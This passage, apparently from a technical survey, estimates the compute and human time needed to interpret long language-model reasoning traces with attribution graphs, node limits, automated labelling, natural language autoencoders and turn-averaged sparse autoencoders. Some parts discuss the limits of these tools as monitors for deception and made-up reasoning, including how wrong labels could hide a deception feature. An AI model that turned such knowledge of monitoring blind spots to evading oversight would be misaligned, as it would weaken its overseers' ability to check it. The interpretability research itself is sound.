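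Building each of the 10,000 graphs from scratch would multiply the number of operations by about 3,300, raising the upper limit to 1.8 × 10²⁵. The factor is less than 10,000 because graphs for earlier tokens cover less text.

Most of that work would be repeated. The edges between two features depend only on the text up to the later feature, so they are the same in every graph that contains both. After building the full matrix once, the analyst would need to add only the rows for the output tokens. With ten likely outputs at each position, this takes 100,000 more backward passes, an increase of 0.3 percent. But the analyst would have to store the full 620 TB matrix.

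### Influence and pruning

Once the edges are in place, the algorithm has to find the nodes that matter for the target token. A direct edge is a poor guide, because a feature can act through several others. Ameisen and colleagues therefore calculate indirect influence. They replace each edge weight with its absolute value and divide each row by its sum. In the resulting matrix A, each entry gives the share of a target's input that comes from one source. The indirect influence matrix is

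B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. A covers direct edges, A² covers paths of two edges, and so on. A node's score is its entry in the target token's row of B. If the graph includes several possible output tokens, the score is an average weighted by their probabilities.

Ameisen and colleagues tested this measure by switching off features in 20 prompts. The influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. However, because the measure takes absolute values, a feature that promotes the target token can receive the same score as one that suppresses it.

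Inverting a matrix by standard methods takes on the order of n³ operations for n nodes. For 36 million nodes, this is about 5 × 10²² operations, more than the upper limit for tracing the edges. *CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls inversion intractable for large feature spaces and describes scoring nodes by their attribution to the output, which takes a single backward pass.

Computing the exact scores does not require an inverse either. Every edge leads to a later layer, so a path in the running example has at most 29 edges and the series for B ends at A²⁹. A program can start from the target token and multiply by A up to 29 times, which takes far less work than finding the edges.

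Pruning ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones that together account for about 80 percent of the total influence. It then keeps the edges that account for about 98 percent of the remaining influence. This typically cuts the nodes by a factor of 10 and the edges by a factor of 500, though both factors vary with prompt length. If a factor of 10 held for the running example, 3.6 million nodes would remain, too many for a person to read.

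### Completeness and replacement scores

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph they can explain. The completeness score is the fraction of the nodes' input that comes from features and tokens rather than error nodes, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the target token. The replacement score is the fraction of influence on the target token, traced along whole paths, that originates in the input tokens rather than error nodes.

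The difference between the completeness score and the replacement score matters for explanations with many steps. Suppose each node in a chain gets 90 percent of its input from the previous node and 10 percent from an error node. The completeness score is 0.9 however long the chain is, but the replacement score is 0.9 raised to the power of the number of steps, which gives 0.81 for two steps and 0.35 for ten.

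The same pattern appears in real graphs. On one prompt, a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders had similar completeness scores, 0.80 and 0.78, but their replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. CLT graphs usually have shorter paths, so errors can enter at fewer steps.

Pruning lowers both scores, because the removed nodes count as errors. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues do this by adding each removed feature's contribution to the error node at the same layer and position. Ameisen and colleagues give the following figures for a graph of a made-up acronym, "The International Advanced Security Group (IASG":

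| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 55, a cut of more than three quarters, lowers completeness by 0.17. Removing another 28 nodes lowers it by a further 0.12. Influence in this graph is concentrated in a few nodes, so it is a good candidate for pruning.

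High scores do not guarantee that the analyst can answer a particular question, because the errors may occur at the most important point. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a message with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its cause. An average over a 10,000-token trace could easily hide a short passage like this.

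### Expanding the most influential nodes first

Pruning a fully built graph makes it easier to read but saves no compute. For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues use an adaptive version of the algorithm that chooses which nodes to expand as it goes. It starts with the output tokens and finds their incoming edges. It then estimates which feature nodes have the most influence, runs backward passes from the top few, and updates the estimates, repeating these steps until it has expanded a set number of nodes. When estimating influence, it counts features it has not expanded as errors.

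Hanna and colleagues' open-source library, circuit-tracer, has a similar limit on feature nodes, because the edge matrix otherwise becomes too large for long inputs. The package page for version 0.5.0 lists a default of 7,500 feature nodes, while an earlier copy of the documentation lists all nodes as the default. An example request on Neuronpedia, a website where visitors can build graphs without writing code, uses a limit of 5,000.

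With a limit of 7,500, the running example needs 7,500 backward passes instead of 36 million. They would take at most 38 minutes on one H100, or about five minutes if they skip the MLPs and the attention-pattern matrices. The work now grows with N, except for attention, which grows with N².

Memory is still a problem. Each row has an entry for every possible source, so 7,500 rows contain 2.7 × 10¹¹ entries and take up about 540 GB. Once the selection is final, the program can discard the columns for features that were not selected. The remaining matrix has 56 million entries and takes up 112 MB, however long the text is.

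Circuit-tracer also saves memory by keeping the transcoders' decoders on disk by default and loading them when needed, so the GPU holds little more than the original model. Hanna and colleagues recommend at least 15 GB of GPU memory for Gemma-2-2B and up to 40 GB for larger models. Offloading reduces the GPU memory used by the dictionary, but not the memory that grows with the text.

The library also runs backward passes in batches, 256 at a time by default. Batching keeps the GPU busy but does not reduce the number of operations, and it takes more memory on longer texts. The derivatives of 256 passes at one layer take up 37 MB for a 20-token prompt and 18 GB for the running example. An analyst with a long trace would therefore have to use smaller batches, which probably use the GPU less efficiently.

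Even with a limit, explaining every output token takes a lot of compute. Each of the 10,000 graphs would need its own 7,500 passes, with each pass covering half the trace on average. The total is at most 5.7 × 10²¹ operations, about the same as for one complete graph. The analyst could avoid some of these operations by reusing rows for features that appear in several graphs.

### What a node limit leaves out

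A fixed limit on nodes covers a smaller share of the active features as the text grows. In the running example, 7,500 nodes cover about 10 percent of the active features for a 20-token prompt. For 10,000 tokens, they cover 0.02 percent, or fewer than one feature per token. With the sparser CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same limit would cover every active feature for the first 32 tokens, but only 0.3 percent of them at 10,000 tokens.

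The features that drop out tend to be those with indirect or spread-out effects, because the algorithm can only estimate a feature's influence through nodes it has already expanded and so finds strong, direct effects first. A feature from early in the trace may never be expanded if it acts through many weak intermediate steps. The same can happen when a feature's effect is spread over hundreds of positions, even if the total effect is large.

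A user may not notice that features are missing, because the graph has the same number of nodes for a short prompt and a long trace and can look equally detailed. The scores reflect the loss only if they count the missing features as errors. If the software instead deletes those features and rescales the remaining edges to sum to one, the scores can be high even when the graph leaves out most of the computation. Before relying on the scores, an analyst should check which method the software uses and rebuild a few graphs with a higher node limit.

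How much the limit matters depends on how models use long texts. If a few tokens determine each output, 7,500 well-chosen nodes may be enough. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues list as an open question whether a few positions would dominate the graphs of texts with thousands of tokens or the computation would be spread out.

Researchers who need many graphs have kept their texts short. He et al. used circuit-tracer to build attribution graphs for lines of code written by Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small chat model, and predicted from each graph whether the line was correct. They limited each graph to 8,192 feature nodes, ran 64 backward passes at a time and skipped prompts longer than 550 characters. This limit is roughly 140 tokens, about one-seventieth the length of the trace in the running example.

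The classifier used summary statistics of each graph, such as the number of active features, the influence of error nodes and the density of edges. Given one wrong line and one correct line of Python, it ranked the wrong one as more suspicious 80 percent of the time. The best method that did not use graphs scored 51 percent, barely better than chance. The results were weaker for C++ (72 percent against 59) and Java (68 against 58).

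Some of the classifier's success may come from text length. He and colleagues had a language model label the lines and told it to mark every line after a violation of the task's requirements as wrong. Wrong lines therefore tend to come later in a program, where there is more text and more features are active. The classifier takes the number of active features as an input, and none of the methods it was compared with uses length alone. Comparing graphs from different points in a trace raises the same problem, since most graph statistics change as the text grows.

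### Explaining attention patterns

Because the attention patterns are frozen, an attribution graph doesn't show how the model finds earlier results. This is a serious gap for reasoning traces, where the model has to find those results before it can use them. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph shows only that the second "Sally" came from the first.

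Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extend the graphs to cover this step. An attention head gives each earlier position a score, and the scores determine how much the current position draws on each of them. The score for a current position q and an earlier position p is

score(q, p) = x_qᵀ W_QK x_p

where x_q and x_p are the activations at the two positions and W_QK is a matrix belonging to the head. Replacing each activation with a sum of SAE features turns the score into a sum over pairs of features, one from each position:

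score(q, p) = Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j (v_iᵀ W_QK v_j) + terms for biases and errors

Here a_i and a_j are the activations of the two features, and v_i and v_j are their directions. The largest terms show which pairs of features contributed most to the head's attention. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt/uncle" features on "Sally" in these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and produced common names for aunts instead.

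With 128 active features at each position, a single attention score has 16,384 pairs of features. The running example has 50 million pairs of positions, and Qwen-2.5-7B has 784 attention heads, so decomposing every score would produce about 6.4 × 10¹⁴ terms, twice the number of possible edges in the ordinary graph.

An analyst can avoid most of them by looking only at heads that carry an important edge. To find these heads, Kamath and colleagues calculated how much each one contributes to the edge. This is difficult with transcoders because information can travel between two features through a sequence of heads, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of layers between the features. They instead trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between adjacent layers, so that each edge passes through at most one attention layer.

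This change also reduces the number of possible edges by a factor of 14 in the running example, where only 27 of the 378 pairs of layers are adjacent. However, SAEs do not replace the MLPs, so effects that pass through an MLP are no longer linear, and an edge may describe only small changes around the values on that particular prompt.

Long texts make attention harder to explain even for a single head. Positions compete for attention, so a high score at one position matters only in comparison with the others. Kamath and colleagues can list the terms for every position, but they have no automatic way to find the important reasons a head ignored the other positions. For the last token of a 10,000-token trace, a full comparison for one head would involve 164 million pairs of features.

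### Building graphs from neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) removes the dictionary and uses the model's own MLP neurons as nodes. This saves the compute needed to train and run a dictionary, and it eliminates the error nodes that come from imperfect reconstruction.

In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, the model had to choose between "does" and "do" after phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like". The sufficiency of a group of neurons was measured by setting all other neurons to their average values and checking how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of that preference, similar to the number of SAE features needed.

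Two choices made this possible. Arora and colleagues measured neurons inside the MLP instead of at its output, which reduced the number of nodes needed by a factor of about 100. They also scored the nodes with RelP, a method that, like the graphs above, replaces the non-linear parts of the model with linear approximations. RelP scores every neuron with one backward pass. The usual alternative, integrated gradients, took ten in their experiments and gave less accurate results.

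Edges still took more computation. To limit their number, the researchers first selected the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which left up to 500,000 possible edges per example. About 100,000 edges were enough to preserve more than 80 percent of the model's preference. The program calculated derivatives one after another, leaving much of the GPU idle.

Researchers also reproduced the Dallas example using neurons. The method selected 257 neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, and the researchers picked out 23 with clear descriptions. These fell into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. Changing the "state" group did not change the top answer, so its role was not confirmed.

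These results conflict with those of Ameisen and colleagues, who found that both kinds of transcoder clearly outperformed neurons. Arora and colleagues point out that the earlier comparison kept neurons with high activations, not those with the largest effect on the output. This selection method could explain much of the difference, but the two groups also used different models and tasks. Arora and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new kind of sparse dictionary compare it with the model's own neurons.

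For long traces, the main saving comes from selecting nodes before calculating edges. An analyst can do this with either dictionary features or neurons, but it is essential with neurons because most of them are active on every token. Qwen-2.5-7B has about 530,000 neurons across its layers, which makes 5.3 billion candidate nodes over 10,000 tokens, compared with 36 million active features.

Arora and colleagues tested only short texts, and their rule for selecting neurons may not suit long texts. In the Dallas example, they kept neurons that accounted for at least 0.5 percent of the total score of the likely outputs. If an output depended equally on 1,000 neurons spread across a long trace, each would account for only 0.1 percent and the graph would be empty.

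## How long people need to read a graph, and what can be automated

Software can build a graph with a few thousand nodes for a 10,000-token trace in under an hour, but someone still has to work out what the nodes mean. This takes an experienced researcher about two hours even for a short prompt. Language models can now label the nodes and sort them into groups for less than a dollar per graph, though some of their labels are wrong in ways that are hard to notice.

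### What an analyst does with a graph

The analyst starts from a graph that the software has already pruned. According to Ameisen and colleagues, it often still contains hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

To find out what a node stands for, the analyst looks at texts on which its feature was most active, some on which it was less active, and the output tokens it promotes or suppresses. Features in early layers are usually easy to label because many respond to a single word or a few related words. Many late features promote a particular output and get labels such as "say Austin". Features in the middle layers are more abstract, and the analyst may also have to look at the features they connect to. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from labels written by a language model but generally found human labels more reliable.

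The analyst then groups features that play the same role on this prompt into supernodes. In the prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. The researchers treated the three as one because only the word's first letter matters for the acronym. The differences between them might matter on another prompt, so each graph needs its own grouping. Ameisen and colleagues tried several automatic clustering methods, but none produced all the groups they needed.

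The analyst follows the edges between supernodes to find a possible explanation, such as the path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". The analyst then tests it by suppressing or replacing supernodes in the original model and measuring the effects. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring these effects, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

The finished explanation usually covers a small part of the graph. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, built a graph with 1,182 features for the Dallas prompt on Gemma-2-2B. A human annotation of the same prompt on Neuronpedia uses 21 features in five supernodes. The annotation's replacement score is 0.30, so most of the influence on the answer runs through nodes it leaves out.

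### Hours per prompt and per trace

Published estimates of the time a person needs to read a graph are similar. In March 2025, Anthropic estimated a few hours for a prompt of tens of words. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) gives one to two researcher-hours for a full annotation, and Birardi and Paulo give about two hours for an experienced analyst. The last two figures both trace back to researchers who helped develop the method, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Beginners would need longer because they would have to learn the interface.

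Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, each satisfying explanation takes about eight hours of work, including the time spent on failed attempts.

The total reading time for a long trace depends on how many tokens the analyst wants to explain. The table assumes two hours per graph and a success rate of one in four.

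| Tokens to explain | Graphs | Hours | Satisfying explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 20th token | 500 | 1,000 | 125 |
| Every token | 10,000 | 20,000 | 2,500 |

A person working 2,000 hours a year would need six months to read 500 graphs and ten years to read 10,000, while the text itself takes half an hour to read.

These figures could be far off. They may be too low because a graph for a late token covers thousands of earlier ones, and longer texts give more complicated graphs. The success rate may also be lower, since many tokens in a trace do not correspond to a clear question. But the figures may instead be too high, because many tokens, such as the second half of a word or a closing bracket, need no explanation, and the same features recur throughout a trace, so the analyst can reuse many labels.

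The success rate matters more when the analyst has to trace an answer through several earlier results, each with its own graph. If the analyst needs five graphs and each has an independent one-in-four chance of success, all five succeed about once in 1,000 attempts.

### Labels written by a language model

Labelling is the easiest step to automate because a feature can keep the same label wherever it is active. The trace in the running example has 36 million active features across its tokens, but they all come from a dictionary of 28 × 32,768 = 917,504 features, each active on an average of 39 tokens. Labelling therefore requires at most 917,504 labels, however long the trace is.

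Patel and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, five texts for each feature, with the most relevant tokens marked. They also gave it the output tokens that the feature most promoted and suppressed, and asked for a short description of the feature. One feature was active on words such as "in" and "the" when a place name followed, and GPT-5 mini labelled it "say capital city".

Labelling and grouping a graph of 585 features cost about $0.60, or a tenth of a cent per feature. At that rate, labelling the whole dictionary in the running example would cost about $940, and labelling the 30 million features of the CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku would cost about $31,000. These estimates are rough because the price includes grouping and because using more examples per feature would cost more. Collecting the examples also requires running the model and the dictionary over a large body of text,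 which takes about 12 H100-hours per billion tokens in the running example.

To test the labels, Patel and colleagues gave a language model the evidence about one feature together with ten descriptions. It picked the right description 80 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance. Some of the failures probably involve features with nearly the same meaning, but one failure in five is high for an analyst who relies on a single label.

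### Grouping features by their descriptions

Patel and colleagues also automated the grouping of features into supernodes. The language model first reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features and proposes supernodes. It then assigns the remaining features in batches of 50, leaving out those that seem irrelevant to the prompt. Finally, it merges supernodes with the same meaning, drops irrelevant ones and moves misplaced features.

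The researchers compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model had to pick which of ten feature descriptions belonged to a supernode. In the other, it had to pick which five of ten texts activated features in the supernode.

| Grouping | Features grouped | Supernodes | Correct feature | Correct texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 34 | 6.6 | 67% | 82% |
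| Automatic, top 50 features | 27 | 7.1 | 81% | 82% |
| Automatic, all features | 208 | 8.3 | 93% | 83% |
| Random | – | – | 22% | 55% |

The feature test probably favours the automatic groups, because the language model formed them by comparing descriptions and the test measures whether the descriptions fit together. People also consider where a feature is active and what it connects to, so their groups may explain a graph better even if the descriptions look less alike. The two kinds of group score about equally on the text test, which depends less on the descriptions.

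The method also found the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts like the Dallas one. In two of the other three, the pruned graph contained the right features but the language model failed to group them. Suppressing the intermediate supernodes made the correct answer less likely, which confirms that the model under study used them.

If the pruned graphs of a long trace stayed at about 585 features each, annotating 500 graphs would cost $300 and annotating all 10,000 would cost $6,000. The hours in the table above would shrink to the time a person needs to check the results. But the method ignores each feature's position, and position matters more in a long text. If a value appears, is rejected, and reappears 3,000 tokens later, the method may group all the features for that value into one supernode.

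Cheap annotation can also help decide which graphs a person should review. Patel and colleagues spent roughly $50 annotating graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, and had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting each one was. They reviewed ten by hand and found two worth presenting. In one, the model continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water. With further sampling, the model named a river, so it may have been planning ahead. At the same rate, a person would review five of 500 graphs from a trace, which would take about ten hours. Nobody knows how many of the 990 unreviewed graphs were interesting.

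### Grouping features by what they do

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) present an automated pipeline that groups features by their inputs and effects. They argue that the usual evidence is too local because it concentrates on the token where a feature is active. In Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activity only in the first three layers.

Their pipeline first builds a graph from MLP neurons and then calculates two lists of numbers for each neuron:

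- The input attribution, xᵢ · ∂m/∂xᵢ, measures how much input token i contributed to the neuron's activation m, where xᵢ is the vector that represents the token.
- The output contribution, m × ∂yⱼ/∂m, measures how much the neuron contributed to yⱼ, the logit of output token j.

Two neurons count as similar if both lists point in similar directions. ADAG takes the harmonic mean of the two similarities, which is low if either one is low, and averages it over all the prompts in which both neurons appear. A standard clustering algorithm then groups the neurons into supernodes, but a person has to choose how many supernodes to form.

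Requiring similarity in both lists keeps neurons with opposite effects out of the same cluster. On a set of prompts about state capitals, with the neurons divided into 64 clusters, almost no pairs within a cluster had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10 percent under k-means, a common clustering method.

Language models then describe each cluster's inputs and outputs. To score a description, ADAG has another model predict the numbers in the list from the description alone, then measures how well the predictions correlate with the real numbers. On eight supernodes that people had put together for the Dallas prompt, the input descriptions scored 0.77 on average, about the same as a human expert's (0.78). The output descriptions scored 0.81, compared with 0.65 for the expert. The comparison favours the language models because ADAG kept the best of 20 attempts.

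In a more practical test, Arora and colleagues studied a prompt in which a rushed user asks about five leftover pills. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful medical advice in 28 percent of its replies. When the researchers switched off a cluster of 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect", the share rose to 88 percent.

ADAG is fast enough for large collections of short texts. The researchers traced 10,000 addition prompts in about six hours on four GPUs, or about 9 GPU-seconds per prompt. ADAG is less suited to a single long trace because it compares neurons across many similar prompts, such as more than 150 variants of the question about pills. An analyst with one trace would have to write variants of it or rely on similarities from a single text.

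### Testing features on new prompts

In Birardi and Paulo's probe prompting method, a language model lists the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five short probe prompts about them. The software then records where each feature is most active on each probe and uses fixed thresholds to assign the feature a role.

The software labelled one feature in the Dallas graph "Say (capital)" because of how it behaved on the probes. The feature was active on the word "is" in the graph, so it might have been a detector for that word, but on the probes it was also active on "the" and "as", always shortly before the word "capital".

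For the Dallas prompt, the method placed 458 of the 1,182 features in eight supernodes. Its replacement score was 0.53, compared with 0.30 for the human annotation, but the score is higher partly because the automatic version includes over 20 times as many features.

A better test is whether changing the groups has the expected effect. The researchers tried to make the model answer "Austin" to questions about 49 other states by suppressing features for the original state and amplifying those for Texas. This worked for 40 states with the automatic Texas groups and 38 with the groups people made. It worked for none with random features, and for at most six with the most influential features chosen regardless of meaning. The success rate of swaps varied by subject: 78 percent for pairs of book characters, 73 percent for states, 42 percent for products and 19 percent for paintings.

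Processing one prompt takes 14 to 24 minutes on a single L4, a small data-centre GPU, so 500 graphs would take 5 to 8 days. The larger obstacle for long traces is that the probes are short and share the original prompt's structure. A feature that responds to a contradiction with something 5,000 tokens earlier would probably not activate on any of them.

### Displaying long graphs

*Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) describes changes to how Neuronpedia displays graphs for longer prompts. When a graph has more than 16 tokens, users can spread out the tokens and scroll sideways. They can also suppress or amplify a supernode in the graph. At the time, prompts for Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, could have at most 64 tokens.

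Scrolling doesn't work well for a graph of 10,000 tokens. At 16 tokens per screen, the graph would be 625 screens wide, and an edge from the start of the trace to the end would cross all of them. A useful display would have to hide or combine most positions, for instance by showing one column per sentence.

### Describing activations in words

Some newer tools describe an activation directly in words, without using features or graphs. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes training an oracle on questions whose correct answers are known from the text that produced the activations. An analyst can ask an oracle about a particular concern, but may miss anything they don't think to ask about.

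A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method, which uses two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a description z, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the description. Training reduces the average squared error

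‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. On three Claude models, the reconstruction accounted for about 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026).

A verbalizer's descriptions are much easier to read than a list of features, but they take far more computation to produce. If each description has 100 tokens and the verbalizer is as large as the original model, describing one position takes about 100 times as much computation as the original model's forward pass for one token. Describing one layer of the running example takes a million tokens. An H100 could generate them in about 30 seconds if it processed many positions at once, but this takes about 6,500 times as many operations as encoding the same layer with an SAE.

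Reading the descriptions is a bigger problem, because those for a 10,000-token trace would run to about 650,000 words, or 50 hours of reading. One description for every 20 tokens would reduce this to two and a half hours. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) extended NLAs to combine activations from several layers and positions, which made them more effective on long transcripts. But even a perfect description would not replace a graph, because it would show what the model represents but not how one position affected another.

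*From Correlation to Cause* reports that NLA descriptions contain verifiably false statements about the model's input, and that further training does not make these less frequent. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that training made descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also added unsupported details.

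This is partly because the training objective rewards descriptions from which the right activation can be recovered, even if some of their claims are false. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which a model scored a true account of an activation against false ones. The true account scored higher in all 320 comparisons with accounts of other activations. When the alternative was a fluent version of the same account with one, two or four false claims, the true account scored higher only 56 to 64 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent.

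Better training may reduce the problem. Chen's alternative method, which trains the verbalizer on the whole range of activations that fit a description, kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported details. Bazzani and Mossing also reduced the number of false claims, but they found that long training can harm performance on some auditing tasks, such as detecting that a misleading hint influenced a model or that the model made something up. For now, an analyst can use the descriptions to decide where to look but should confirm any important claim by another method.

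### Wrong labels and how to catch them

The main objection to automation is that labels can be wrong or too coarse, and a graph with wrong labels looks as convincing as one with correct labels. Ameisen and colleagues describe a feature that was active when Claude 3.5 Haiku added a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. From the example texts, they had thought it represented sums ending in 5. They could correct the mistake because they had run all 10,000 additions of two numbers below 100 and could see which ones activated the feature. Refusal and deception have no such complete list of cases to check a label against.

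People made this mistake when working from the same kind of examples that language models receive, so automatic labelling is likely to repeat it. When Patel and colleagues tried their method on arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to show the known steps. In a reasoning trace, labels this coarse could hide whether the model did a calculation at all. A feature for "6 plus 9" is evidence of addition, but a feature for "ends in 5" might also be active when the model copies a number from the prompt.

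Labels can be scored and tested, but whether this helps depends on the test. In the addition example, both labels fit the texts that activated the feature most, so a score based on those texts would not tell them apart. The prompt "7 + 8 =" would, because its sum ends in 5 but the feature should stay inactive. Birardi and Paulo suggest adding near-miss probes like this to their method, which currently uses only variations on the original concepts.

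Interventions can also show that a label is wrong. In the experiment with the pills, ADAG labelled one cluster "medication safety deflection". If the label were right, switching off the cluster should have made harmful advice more common. Instead, the harmful advice disappeared.

To check an explanation, an analyst only has to test the labels of the supernodes it depends on. There are typically five to ten of these, so the testing is manageable even though the model may have to regenerate thousands of tokens for each intervention. An analyst who wants to report that a trace contains no deception would have to test every label, because any of the dictionary's 917,504 features could be a mislabelled feature for deception.

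## Averaging features over a sentence or a turn

An analyst can shorten a long trace by recording one set of features per sentence instead of one per token. If sentences average 25 tokens, the 10,000-token output in the running example has 400 of them. With 128 active features per sentence and layer, the total number of active features falls from 36 million to 1.4 million, and their storage falls from 143 MB to 5.7 MB. A single set for the whole trace would have 3,584 active features.

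The information left out of the shorter description depends on the length of the span (the sentence, turn or other stretch of text) and on whether the analyst combines the tokens before or after running the encoder.

### Pooling and averaging

Pooling encodes every token, then combines each feature's values over the span by sum, mean or maximum. Averaging takes the mean of the model's activations over the span and encodes that mean once.

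The results differ because the encoder keeps only the largest values. Before that step, each feature's raw value is a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant, so the raw value for an averaged activation is exactly the average of the tokens' raw values. Dropping the smaller values breaks this equality. Suppose a dictionary has five features, keeps one per token (k = 1), and gives these raw values for "Slice the ripe tomatoes":

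| Feature | Slice | the | ripe | tomatoes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| "slice" | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| "the" | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| "ripe" | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| "tomatoes" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 |

On every token, the feature for that word is stronger than the cooking feature, so selecting the strongest feature drops the cooking feature each time. Averaging after selection gives each word feature a value of 2 and the cooking feature a value of 0. If the analyst averages the raw values before selecting, the cooking feature has the largest average and is the only one kept. Real dictionaries keep many more features per token, but a weak, steady feature must still rank high enough against strong, brief ones at every position to be kept there.

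Encoding 400 averages instead of all 10,000 tokens cuts the encoding time on an H100 from 0.13 seconds to about 5 milliseconds. Both methods still need the model's forward pass, so averaging saves only about a quarter of the total GPU time.

A per-token SAE reconstructs averaged activations poorly. When Der and colleagues passed turn averages through theirs, it failed to reconstruct 35.5 percent of their squared size, compared with 9.7 percent for an SAE trained on averages. Unlike the activations on a single token, an average over a hundred tokens contains a little of everything that was active on any of them. An SAE trained on averages can learn directions for the mixtures that recur, while a per-token SAE has to represent them by combining directions it learned from single tokens.

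The mismatch is worse when the SAE trained on averages is applied to single tokens. Its error was 1.8 times the squared size of the activations, compared with 1 for an SAE that always outputs zeros.

### Training on averaged turns

Der and colleagues trained their turn-averaged SAE on the assistant's replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots. They averaged the layer 19 activations of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct over each reply and left the SAE's architecture and loss unchanged. Each reply is one training example, whatever its length. The 1.58 million replies contain 266 million tokens, or about 170 each. One pass over the averages took 1.5 hours on four H100s.

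Averaging is like applying a low-pass filter, which removes fast changes from a signal and keeps slow ones. A reply's topic or tone pushes many of its activations in the same direction, so that effect remains in the average. The details of individual words differ from token to token and largely cancel out.

To keep some of that detail, Der and colleagues also trained a nested SAE, in which the first h features form an inner group that has to describe the turn. Its loss is

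L = Σ_t ‖dec(enc(x_t)) − x_t‖² + α ‖dec_h(enc(x̄)[0:h]) − x̄‖²

where x_t is the activation at token t, x̄ is the average over the turn, and dec_h is the decoder restricted to the inner group. The sum over t measures how well all the features together reconstruct each token, and the part weighted by α measures how well the inner group alone reconstructs the average. In the main version, h is 16,384, half of the dictionary, and α is 1.

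A decoupled version uses two SAEs, one for the turn average and one for the difference between each token and that average. Each keeps 64 features, so the total is again 128. The table gives the share of squared size that each design did not reconstruct on held-out turns.

| SAE | Turn averages | Single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Per-token | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |
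| Decoupled | 0.128 | 0.212 |

The nested SAE comes close to the best result in both columns. The decoupled version is worse in both, and it is also unsuitable for tracing influence because its two sets of features have no causal connection. Changing a turn-level feature shifts every token's activation by the same amount, so each token's difference from the average stays the same.

The errors in the two columns measure different things. The error of 0.097 on averages leaves out whatever averaging had already removed, so it does not mean that the turn-averaged SAE preserves more of the text than the per-token SAE.

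### Which features describe a reply best

Der and colleagues used 2,000 held-out replies to test what can be learned about a text from its features. For each reply, they made five lists of feature descriptions: one from the turn-averaged SAE and two each from the per-token and nested SAEs, one pooled by sum and the other by maximum. Claude also wrote a 24-field summary of each reply, covering aspects such as topic, structure, tone and purpose.

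One test measured how well a list identifies its text by asking a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to pick which of ten texts the list described. The other tests measured coverage, or how completely a list describes the reply. In the pairwise test, the judge saw the summary and two lists and chose the more complete list. In the ranking test, it ranked all five lists. The last test used no judge. Instead, the researchers converted the summary fields and the feature descriptions into vectors and measured their similarity.

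| Features | Right text out of ten | Pairwise wins | Average rank | Similarity to summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 73.9% | 87.9% | 2.03 | 0.663 |
| Per-token, maximum | 95.0% | 67.0% | 2.47 | 0.617 |
| Per-token, sum | 87.0% | 60.2% | 2.36 | 0.647 |
| Nested, sum | 70.6% | 31.5% | 3.36 | 0.658 |
| Nested, maximum | 57.3% | 3.4% | 4.79 | 0.640 |

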